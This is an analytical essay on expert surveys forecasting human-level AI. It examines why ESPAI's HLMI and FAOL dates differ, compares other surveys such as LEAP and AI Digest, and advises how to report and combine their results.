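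Sarma and colleagues say "not all" because people with similar training, who work in the same organizations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to a few disputes, mainly over whether larger versions of current AI systems will be enough for AGI or a fundamentally new approach will be needed. Two researchers could both take "every task" to include running a laboratory and still give dates decades apart because they disagreed about whether larger versions would be enough. Their disagreement would be empirical, and Sarma and colleagues describe evidence that could settle it, such as whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar problems. Such evidence could not settle a purely definitional disagreement, because the two people would already agree about what every future machine could do and differ only over whether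 to call it HLMI.

The conclusion is a judgment based on a literature review, not a measurement. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers directed and checked. The review also overstates how easily the distinction between stages explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because it treats FAOL as requiring deployment, which the survey told respondents to ignore.

Neither figure in the variance calculation, 27% for definitions and 73% for everything else, measures what its label suggests. The 27% is the effect of the whole question block, and some or all of it may come from the earlier questions about jobs or from unstable judgment. The 73% includes differences in how people read the same definition. Sarma and colleagues write that disagreement remains with definitions held constant, but the survey meets that condition only in part, because it held the wording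 constant and not how people understood it.

Questions about more concrete milestones provide a better test, since people should agree much more closely about a single familiar job if different readings of "every task" caused most of the disagreement about HLMI. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski published, forecasts varied more for a retail salesperson's job than for HLMI. The middle 70% of forecasts that machines could do the job by 2043 ran from 10% to 98%, compared with 4% to 75% for HLMI by the same year. Percentages have more room to vary when the typical answer is near 50%, as it was for the salesperson, and people could still differ over what "better and more cheaply" means in a shop. But different readings of one phrase seem unlikely to produce a range that wide.

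Sarma and colleagues give an example from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that leaves even less room for interpretation. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. Although they might have had different ideas of how much human help was allowed, they could hardly have disagreed about what it means to solve one of seven named problems.

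These examples are convincing evidence that differences in how respondents understood the questions don't explain the whole gap between the arms. Such differences plausibly explain some of it, but we can't tell from the survey how much. The data are also consistent with the unlikely possibility that every respondent understood the questions as the organizers intended and the whole gap came from unstable judgment.

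### An experiment that could separate the readings

A new survey could independently vary the three main differences between the HLMI and FAOL blocks: the term with its definition, the earlier questions about jobs, and the assumption about disruption. Two settings for each would give eight versions of the block, of which ESPAI has used only two. Testing the other six as well would show how much each difference contributes to the gap in forecasts.

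Since the effects probably multiply waiting times, an analyst would express them as ratios. For example, changing the term might double the median wait, adding the job questions might multiply it by 1.5, and removing the assumption might multiply it by 1.17. Together these would multiply the wait by 2 × 1.5 × 1.17 ≈ 3.5, the ratio of 70 years to 20. (The numbers are invented, and the effects might interact.) If answers vary as much as they did in 2023, about 700 people answering in years would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting any one change that lengthened waits by a quarter. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents.

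The same people should then answer the other question too, with the order of the two questions randomized. Only the first answers can isolate the effect of the wording, because someone who has just given a date for "every task" may choose a date for "all occupations" to match it. The second answers show whether one person sees a difference between the milestones. After that, the survey could display both dates, present the argument that HLMI implies FAOL, and invite the respondent to revise either date or explain why both should stand. If most people moved their FAOL date earlier, the HLMI date would more likely reflect their considered view, whereas the FAOL date would if they moved HLMI later.

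Dates alone would not show what respondents had pictured, so the study would also need interviews. Grace and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and students to test new survey questions. In this study, the interviews should come right after the first answer, before the other question can suggest an interpretation. The interviewer could ask respondents which task they thought machines would master last, whether they counted running a laboratory as a task, and whether they had imagined machines that could do the work or machines that were already doing it. The people who classify the interview answers should not know which dates the respondents gave. A short checklist of the same points would extend the test to everyone in the survey.

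Each reading predicts a different pattern.

| Reading | When the same person answers both questions | When people describe what they pictured |
|---|---|---|
| The questions name different events | Most people put FAOL much later, whichever question comes first, and stand by both dates | They name work that FAOL includes and HLMI leaves out |
| Judgment of a single event is unstable | The second date stays close to the first, so both depend on which question came first | They describe the same milestone for both questions |
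| People read "task" differently | Some people give very different dates and others give nearly the same date twice | Those who picture narrow problems give earlier HLMI dates than those who count whole jobs |

The eight versions would help interpret these patterns. If the assumption about disruption accounted for most of the difference, the two questions would in effect be about different events, since one is about an undisturbed world and the other is about the world as it may turn out. If the job questions accounted for most of it, the result would be ambiguous. The wording of the definition would be the same, which would suggest unstable judgment, but the job questions might have changed what people took the definition to cover. The interviews would be needed to decide between these two explanations.

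The study could also divide up the variation within each arm. If researchers sorted HLMI respondents by what they had pictured, and the variance fell from 0.170 to an average of 0.119 within groups, different readings would account for 30% of the spread. To measure noise, they could repeat the question a few weeks later, too soon for much real change of opinion. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.7, noise would account for roughly another 30%, leaving about 40% for different expectations. The first round would have to be large enough to allow for dropouts. After a three-year wait, Zhang and colleagues got usable pairs of answers from only 14% of the people they wrote to, though fewer people should drop out over a few weeks.

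## Comparing surveys that use other definitions and dates

Other surveys have also asked when AI will match human workers, but their results are hard to use for choosing between ESPAI's 2047 and 2116 because surveys often use the same name for different thresholds. Müller and Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence" was much less demanding than AI Impacts', and Zhang and colleagues use the abbreviation HLMI for both their own definition and ESPAI's in a single paper.

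### Which definition is harder

Definitions of human-level AI differ in how much work the machines must do, whether that includes physical work, which people they must match, what they may cost, and whether they must exist or only be feasible. One definition is harder to meet than another if any machines that met it would also meet the other, so anyone who understands both should give the harder one the same date or a later one. The argument that FAOL can't come after HLMI uses the same reasoning.

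ESPAI's definition of HLMI is harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines that beat human workers at every task could also carry out most professions as well as a typical person. It is also harder to meet than the definition in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

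Many pairs of definitions cannot be ranked by difficulty, so a forecaster could consistently expect either milestone in the pair to come first. In 2026, the LEAP panel was asked about an AI that could do most non-physical work better than a professional at the 90th percentile. An AI that did all desk work superbly but couldn't lay bricks would pass LEAP's test and fail ESPAI's. Machines that beat the average worker at everything but lost to the best tenth of lawyers would fail LEAP's test, though they might pass ESPAI's, which doesn't specify which human workers they must beat.

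### The surveys side by side

The table gives the main features of six surveys in chronological order. For one of them, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and asked each of them about several thresholds. For another, AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, invited its readers and followers to predict AI progress during 2025 and also asked them about HLMI.

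| Survey | Date asked | Respondents | Share of tasks | Mental or physical work | Human comparator | Cost condition | Feasibility or existence | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (history) | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions | Not specified | Typical human | None | Existence | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues (history) | Summer 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | Both | Typical human | None | Feasibility | 2028, 2043 or 2068 |
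| Zhang and colleagues (history) | 2019–20 | 289 conference authors | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Both | Median person paid to do the task | None | Existence | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023, HLMI | October 2023 | 1,714 authors | Every task | Both | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Existence, ignoring adoption | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2023, FAOL | October 2023 | 774 authors | Every occupation | Both | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Feasibility | 2116 |
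| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 421 volunteers | Every task, or every cognitive task | Sources differ | Humans | Sources differ | Existence | 2030 |
| LEAP wave 8 | April–May 2026 | AI experts on a standing panel | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Mental | 90th-percentile professional | At most five times human cost | On sale, and a majority of the panel agrees | 2050, if before 2100 |

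The rows marked "history" record what people thought before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They help show how opinion has changed, but citing 2040 or 2060 as what experts now expect is a mistake.

The last column mixes different kinds of average. The ESPAI years come from a mean of fitted curves. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but took the median of each of the curve's two parameters across respondents. The years for Gruetzemacher and colleagues are 2018 plus the median waits of 10, 25 and 50 years. Switching between the first two methods makes little difference to a 50% date. When Zhang and colleagues applied theirs to the 2016 ESPAI data, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2058.

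The 2030 figure in the AI Digest row appears in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an invitation to take the next year's survey, but it comes from people who took the survey for 2025. In that invitation, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the same survey, quotes ESPAI's definition word for word and adds that it seems to include robotics. These two accounts of the survey's definition can't both be accurate, so anyone citing 2030 should check the questionnaire.

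### LEAP's definition and its conditional date

LEAP wave 8 is the most recent of these surveys, and its result is the easiest to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two criteria. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

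The definition is lenient about errors and cost. An AI lawyer could fail at one task in ten and still qualify, and it could cost $500 for work that a person does for $100. But the system has to succeed in *every* occupation of this kind, so a single difficult one could delay AGI for years. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it won't rise if AI tools make professionals better at their jobs.

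In a footnote to its announcement, the institute describes the AGI question differently, as a forecast of the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The top performer in a profession is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile. The definition in the main text is fuller and probably more reliable, but it is worth checking against the published questionnaire.

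Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert put this probability at 80%. Panelists then assumed that this would happen and forecast the year. The experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The announcement's heading reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", without the condition. A reader could easily conclude that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050, but that is too high. The overall probability for a year *t* is

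P(by *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by *t*, given before 2100)

With 80% for the first factor, the dates become:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058.

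This is an estimate, because it multiplies medians from two separate questions. Suppose three panelists give 95%, 80% and 50% for the first step, and chances of 50%, 30% and 90% by 2050 for the second. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 47.5%, 24% and 45%, with a median of 45%. Calculating the exact figure therefore requires the individual answers. Anyone who answered less than 50% to the first question has an overall chance below 50% for every year before 2100.

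The condition matters when comparing LEAP with ESPAI, whose curves are fitted on the assumption that the milestone will eventually arrive. With the same condition, ESPAI's median is the year when its curve reaches half its 2100 value. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, so it must be slightly below 80% in 2100. Half of that is just under 40%, which the curve reaches in about 2041. If HLMI arrives before 2100, the ESPAI forecast therefore implies an even chance of it by about 2041, nine years before the LEAP date of 2050. Comparing ESPAI's unadjusted date of 2047 with 2050 makes the surveys look much closer than they are.

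### Whether easier definitions give earlier dates

Definitions don't explain most of the differences between surveys, because the easier ones don't consistently have earlier dates. ESPAI's HLMI is harder than the milestone in Zhang and colleagues' survey, but its date is 13 years earlier. The AI Digest survey used one of the hardest definitions and has one of the earliest dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey used one of the easiest definitions, but its date of 2040 is only seven years before ESPAI's 2047.

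The surveys also differ in when they took place and who answered, so this comparison does not show that definitions are unimportant. Either difference can matter as much as the definition. The HLMI date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, although the wording stayed the same.

The choice of respondents can have an even larger effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by Toby Walsh that put the same HLMI question to three groups. The median was 2065 for authors at two AI conferences, 2061 for a group of roboticists and engineers, and 2039 for readers of an online article about a poker-playing AI. In the 2018 conference survey, people at a meeting devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates for every threshold than people at the two general conferences. Enthusiasts for human-level AI also made up more than 40% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and they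 gave the earliest dates there too. This may partly explain why the oldest survey in the table has such an early date.

ESPAI 2023 and the AI Digest survey are the closest to a matched pair in the table, if Epoch AI is right that they used the same definition. They took place little more than a year apart, but ESPAI's date is 2047 and AI Digest's is 2030. Some of this 17-year gap comes from how ESPAI combines its answers, since the median answer among respondents who answered in years was 20 years, or 2043. Most of the remaining 13 years probably comes from who took part. AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Of the 73% of its respondents who had some experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less. Three-quarters of all its respondents saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

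Comparisons within a single survey avoid most of these problems, and they do show earlier dates for easier definitions. In 2018, the same respondents gave a median of 10 years for machines to be able to do 50% of paid tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. Five of the 164 respondents indicated that machines would never do 50% of human tasks, and 15 indicated that they would never do 99%. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the median, so the hardest few tasks have a large influence on the date. This fits the idea that FAOL respondents gave late dates because they had just looked for an especially difficult job.

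Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about a single system that could do a wide range of tasks, rather than a collection of specialized ones. For 90% of tasks, the median forecast was 32.5 years for the single system and 25 years for the collection. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years, although a curve fitted to the answers gave a date about six years later for the single system.

These respondents saw the thresholds in ascending order, which made it easy to keep their answers consistent. In ESPAI, different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, and their forecast dates fell in an order that the definitions seem to rule out. People may pay much less attention to how the definitions relate when they see only one than when they see several together.

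The 2019 survey provides some evidence on that possibility. Zhang and colleagues gave a new sample their own, easier definition, and gave ESPAI's definition to the 49 people they had recontacted. The new sample's date was 2060 and the recontacted group's was 2076, a gap in the expected direction. But the 49 were not a random sample. In 2016 they had already given a later date than ESPAI respondents as a whole (2062 against 2058, by the same method). People who had been undergraduates in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were also half as common among those who replied to the second survey as among those who didn't. And a difference of this size could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

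The comparison with 2016 is more troubling. The new sample in 2019 came from the same two conferences and was asked about an easier milestone, but its date of 2060 was two years later than the 2016 date. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that opinion was stable. Opinion might also have moved later while the easier definition pulled the date earlier, or respondents might not have paid much attention to the difference between "every task" and "more than 90%". We can't tell from these two surveys which explanation is right.

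### What has happened since October 2023

The forecasts of 2047 and 2116 are now three years old. The passage of time affects a forecast even if there is no news. ESPAI respondents collectively gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that 10% is gone, and the new 50% point is where the original curve reaches

10% + (90% / 2) = 55%

which is around 2050. Someone who learned nothing else from those years should therefore expect HLMI slightly later than before.

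However, there has been a lot of news, and most of it points the other way, most clearly in mathematics. The 2023 forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. When AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, the median was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd reports that OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

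These results also bear on whether AI would solve such a problem by 2040, a question on which Sarma and colleagues noted that LEAP's experts were split. The experts disagreed about what would happen, so an event of this kind can settle the question. If the September solution stands, the squared error is at most (1 − 0.81)² = 0.036 for the quarter of experts most confident that AI would succeed and at least (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 for the most doubtful quarter.

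The old HLMI date can't be corrected by the same factor. If the September solution marks the mathematical milestone, it took about 3 years instead of the forecast 27, a ninth of the time. Dividing the HLMI forecast by nine as well gives 24 / 9 ≈ 2.7 years, which would have put HLMI in the middle of 2026, but it did not arrive then. The 2023 forecasts had placed HLMI three years before the mathematical problem, so respondents misjudged the order of events as well as the speed, and a single correction factor can't change the order.

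### Forecasts checked against events

Several people have compared recent forecasts with what happened. Epoch AI did this for the AI Digest survey, whose respondents had predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
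| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the forecasts for revenue and public concern were wrong by a factor of two or more, in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project wrote that, because the same people's median forecast for HLMI was 2030, their success on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that AI was on track to reach HLMI that year.

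Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did slightly worse on these questions than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. "Naively" is the right word, because a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes real work difficult. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't show whether benchmarks do leave that out.

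LEAP's panel did less well. Todd, who is a member, found that superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated recent progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

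The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median LEAP expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Todd forecast 23% for the benchmark by the end of 2026, and the best score had reached 53% a year earlier.

Wave 8 also asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert needs. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had measured just over 3 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

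These comparisons mostly involve benchmarks and company revenue, which are easy to score. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. There is good evidence that many experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at well-specified problems, but little evidence either way about the kind of work that FAOL respondents thought would take longest to automate. If HLMI respondents read "task" narrowly, the evidence since 2023 is a stronger reason to doubt the HLMI forecast of 2047 than the FAOL forecast of 2116.

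Experts' opinions do not necessarily change as fast as the technology. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. The second round, however, came before the mathematical results of the autumn.

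### Forecasts from autumn 2026

More recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but they come from small groups and use other definitions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on November 10, forecasts two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when it would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and the update also describes it as able to automate all white-collar work. All six contributors think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

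The change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

The ESPAI milestone closest to a superhuman AI researcher is the automation of AI researchers' occupation, which the 2023 forecast put later than 2050. The two thresholds are similar enough that the gap of more than two decades is mostly a real difference in expectations. The gap can't show how far AI researchers in general have changed their minds, because the contributors already expected rapid progress and all work for or with one organization.

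These forecasts are also conditional, since they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%

so an event that is likely under the condition becomes slightly less likely than not. (The numbers are invented.) ESPAI's HLMI question has a condition too, that science continues without major negative disruption, but a deliberate pause in AI development might not count as one. The two sets of forecasts may therefore exclude different futures.

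News reports can blur these distinctions further. According to the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, a harder threshold than HLMI, and "as soon as" describes the early end of a range. Neither ESPAI nor LEAP dates are forecasts of that kind, so placing them next to the headline would exaggerate how much expert opinion has moved.

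A large new survey of AI researchers that repeated ESPAI's wording would be a much better guide, but nobody seems to have published one from autumn 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This opinion about policy can't replace a forecast date, because someone might want a slowdown whether they expect HLMI in 2030 or 2060. The newest round of ESPAI, with 1,580 respondents, dates from December 2024, almost two years before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

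## Choosing between separate results, a combined result and a single result

Anyone who cites the survey has to choose how to report two dates that are 69 years apart. They can give both, as Grace and colleagues do. They can give a combined date, such as 2073, which Adamczewski calculated by pooling the answers to the two questions. Or they can give only the date that suits their purpose. The right choice depends partly on what caused the gap, which nobody has established.

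### Giving both results

Grace and colleagues put the two forecasts in separate subsections of their article and state both in the abstract. This is the safest choice while the cause of the gap is unknown, because readers can use the results sensibly without knowing the cause. If the questions describe different events, each date is a forecast of its own event. If they describe the same event, the difference between the dates shows how much the answer depends on wording.

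Adamczewski objects that most readers will remember only one headline number, and that if an article gives two, they can easily pick the one that fits their preconceptions. Someone who expects powerful AI soon can cite 2047, and a sceptic can cite 2116. Adamczewski considers trying to prevent this by presenting the results separately "largely futile". He found that most papers reporting either forecast give only the HLMI one.

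A combined date doesn't remove the temptation. The forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* quotes Adamczewski's combined result, then offers a bet to people who expect AI much sooner than the median expert. Its author would pay $10,000 if superintelligent AI arrives by the end of 2028, as judged by the forecasting site Metaculus, and would receive $10,000 if it doesn't. The title is fair to readers who have seen only 2047, since the combined date of 2073 is 26 years later, but for readers who have seen only 2116, the combined date is 43 years earlier than they have been told.

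### How the combined forecast works

Adamczewski pooled everyone's curves and aggregated them as if all respondents had answered the same question. Because 1,714 people answered about HLMI and only 774 about FAOL, HLMI answers would have made up 69% of the pool. To give the questions equal weight, Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers at random, with repeats allowed. Matching the 1,714 HLMI answers this way uses each FAOL answer 2.2 times on average. The repeats add no information, so the FAOL half of the pool is still only as precise as 774 answers allow.

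The resulting forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

The choice of weights moves the combined result by about a decade. For a rough estimate, we can draw straight lines between the known points of the original curves (50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110 for HLMI, 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110 for FAOL) and average the lines. The average reaches 50% in about 2079 with equal weights and in about 2067 with weights based on the number of respondents. Both dates are probably somewhat late, because the real curves flatten as they rise. Equal weights are more sensible, since the number of respondents reflects only how AI Impacts divided up its survey, not which wording is better.

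Besides pooling, Adamczewski used the median of the individual curves for the combined forecast, while the published forecasts use the mean. The next table approximately separates the effects of these two changes.

| | Chance by 2048 | Chance by 2103 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | About 50% | Just under 80% |
| FAOL, original method | Just under 20% | Just under 50% |
| Average of these two | About 35% | Just under 65% |
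| Adamczewski's combined forecast | 20% | 80% |

The difference between the last two rows comes almost entirely from using the median. This explains why the combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original curve (2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL). Averaging those two curves could not produce a year earlier than both. Using the median affects the 50% year much less. A writer who cites 2048 and 2103 should therefore mention the median as well as the pooling.

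### Whether the combined date answers any question

The main objection to pooling is that averaging the answers to two different questions may produce a forecast that is wrong for both. Suppose every researcher were certain that machines would master all well-specified tasks in 2043 and all jobs in 2093. If half were asked about the tasks and half about the jobs, the pooled probability would be 0% until 2043, 50% for the next fifty years and 100% after that. A reader would conclude that researchers were evenly split over a single event, even though they all agreed on when each of the two events would happen.

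Adamczewski replies that the survey already pools different questions. The published HLMI date of 2047 combines fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which give 2057 and 2040 respectively when analyzed separately, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should also reject the published date. Grace and colleagues report both separate dates, but not as headline results. Adamczewski adds that scientists routinely combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others, and that the separate results should stay available.

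This answers a blanket objection to averaging, but averaging the answers given in years with those given in percentages is easier to justify than averaging HLMI with FAOL. People who gave years and people who gave percentages read the same definition of HLMI, so their answers measure the same quantity, and averaging them may cancel some of the error. HLMI and FAOL measure the same quantity only if respondents took "every task" to cover everything that "all occupations" covers, and there is good reason to doubt that many did. Even if they did, averaging would help only if one wording made the dates too early and the other too late. If the HLMI dates are too early because respondents overlooked the hardest tasks, and the FAOL dates are about right, then the combined date of 2073 is also too early.

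Grace and colleagues set a stricter standard when they pooled two versions of another question. They asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. Among 1,329 people, the two versions produced almost the same answers (*p* = 0.56), so the researchers combined them. Similarly, AI Impacts treats its result on extinction risk as robust because four differently worded questions got similar answers. The HLMI and FAOL questions fall far short of this standard because their answers were very different. Pooling is more necessary when answers differ, but that doesn't make it more reliable.

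Adamczewski has "moderate" confidence that combining the questions improves on earlier analyses, and "very high" confidence in showing the range of responses. That seems about right. The combined forecast is a reasonable compromise for someone who believes the two questions are about the same event and has no reason to trust either wording more.

### A labor ministry planning for job loss

A user with a particular decision to make may need only one result, and it may not be either headline date. A labor ministry, for example, needs to know when the first occupations will become automatable. FAOL is about occupations, but it gives the date for the last one. The 2023 forecast gave truck driving an even chance of becoming automatable by about 2035, some eighty years before the FAOL date of 2116, so a ministry that planned around FAOL would miss the period in which it had most to do.

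The dates for single occupations are therefore more useful to the ministry, but they cover only feasibility, not how fast employers would adopt the machines. They also mark only the point when machines can do all of an occupation's work, and jobs can disappear long before then. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people and machines take over 60% of the work. If customers want the same amount of work as before, 400 people can do the rest and 600 jobs are lost, even though the occupation is not fully automatable. If lower prices double the demand, the occupation needs 800 people and loses only 200 jobs. A ministry can't tell from HLMI or FAOL which of these outcomes to expect.

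Surveys about partial automation and unemployment come closer to what a ministry has to plan for. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups disagreed much more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect employment. These are still only expectations, and Anthropic's staff are not typical workers.

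### A body planning safeguards for AI that can do research

A public body may want safeguards in place before AI can do AI research, because such systems might then speed up their own development. HLMI and FAOL are both too broad for this purpose, since they also require machines to do surgery and everything else.

The best match in the survey is the occupation of AI researcher. In the 2023 forecast, the chance that this job could be automated did not reach 50% until after 2050. AI Impacts (2022) asked about "present-day occupations" and listed this one by name without describing the work, so respondents had to decide for themselves what the job included. The answers were also unstable, with the average predicted wait falling by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023 (confidence interval 9 to 35 years).

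The body would also want warning signs before full automation, and some of the narrow tasks can provide them. In the 2023 forecast, AI had at least an even chance of being able to fine-tune an open-source language model without help by 2028, of replicating a published machine learning study by about 2035, and of carrying out a study and writing it up by about 2042.

None of these dates shows how much AI would speed up research, which may matter more to this body than when the last human researcher becomes unnecessary. Grace and colleagues asked about this without asking for a date. They presented the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years, and the median respondent gave it an "even chance" of being broadly correct. The median estimates of the chance that HLMI would dramatically speed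 up technological progress worldwide were 20% within two years of its arrival and 80% within thirty years.

For a current forecast, the body should look beyond the survey. It needs to know about something close to the "superhuman AI researcher" that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Before their November update, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The body should be cautious about a forecast that changes this fast, especially as METR, whose estimate prompted the change, thought AI progress at Anthropic might be between 1.3 and 3 times its historical rate. But relying on the 2023 date instead would be risky, since Todd found that AI experts' recent forecasts mostly underestimated the speed of progress.

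### FAOL as a stand-in for artificial general intelligence

Many people who cite the survey want a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that neither question uses. HLMI sounds closer to AGI than FAOL does, because most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, not what happens to jobs. But FAOL is arguably the better stand-in if respondents took "task" to mean a narrow, well-specified problem, because they are less likely to have read a job that way. The HLMI date would then be a forecast for machines that might still be unable to do an AI researcher's work, and few people who worry about AGI would count such machines as AGI.

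The argument is a good reason not to relabel 2047 as "the year experts expect AGI", but a less convincing reason to use 2116 instead. FAOL includes every physical job, which many definitions of AGI leave out, and the most difficult occupation can delay it by decades. The 2116 date is also partly an extrapolation, so it is safer to read it as "late this century, later or perhaps never" than as a particular year. For readers who mainly care whether AI can do open-ended intellectual work, the forecast for automating the job of AI researcher is probably a better stand-in than either 2047 or 2116.

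### Two points on the curve

Whichever result a writer chooses, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on its probability curve rather than only the year with a 50% chance. Adamczewski's recalculated HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Reporting only 2047 would make it sound like a due date, though the curve leaves a substantial chance that HLMI arrives long before or after then. A forecast with a 20% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2050 would have almost the same median but would require very different plans.

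The early part of the curve is often what matters for a decision. Suppose that preparing costs *C*, that being caught unprepared costs *L*, and that preparation would prevent the whole loss. Preparing is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the chance that the event happens in the period the preparation covers. If being unprepared would cost ten times as much as preparing, the body should act once the chance exceeds 10%. The published 10% years are 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. A planner who works with 10% chances therefore has much less riding on the choice of question than one who waits for 50%.

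The best pair of probabilities to report depends on the result. For separate results, 10% and 50% work well because the article gives the years for both probabilities on both questions. An 80% year would be misleading for FAOL, since it falls in the twenty-ninth century. For the combined forecast, Adamczewski uses 20% and 80% and notes that rounding the years to 2050 and 2100 loses nothing of value.

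Two points from the aggregate forecast show how uncertain it is, but not how much the experts disagree. If there is room for another sentence, it should give the range of opinion. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of experts put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

### A rule for choosing

A writer should give both results whenever the claim is about what AI researchers in general expect, such as when AI will match humans or when AGI will arrive. The two dates are competing answers to the reader's question, and giving only one hides the fact that the forecast depends on how the question was worded.

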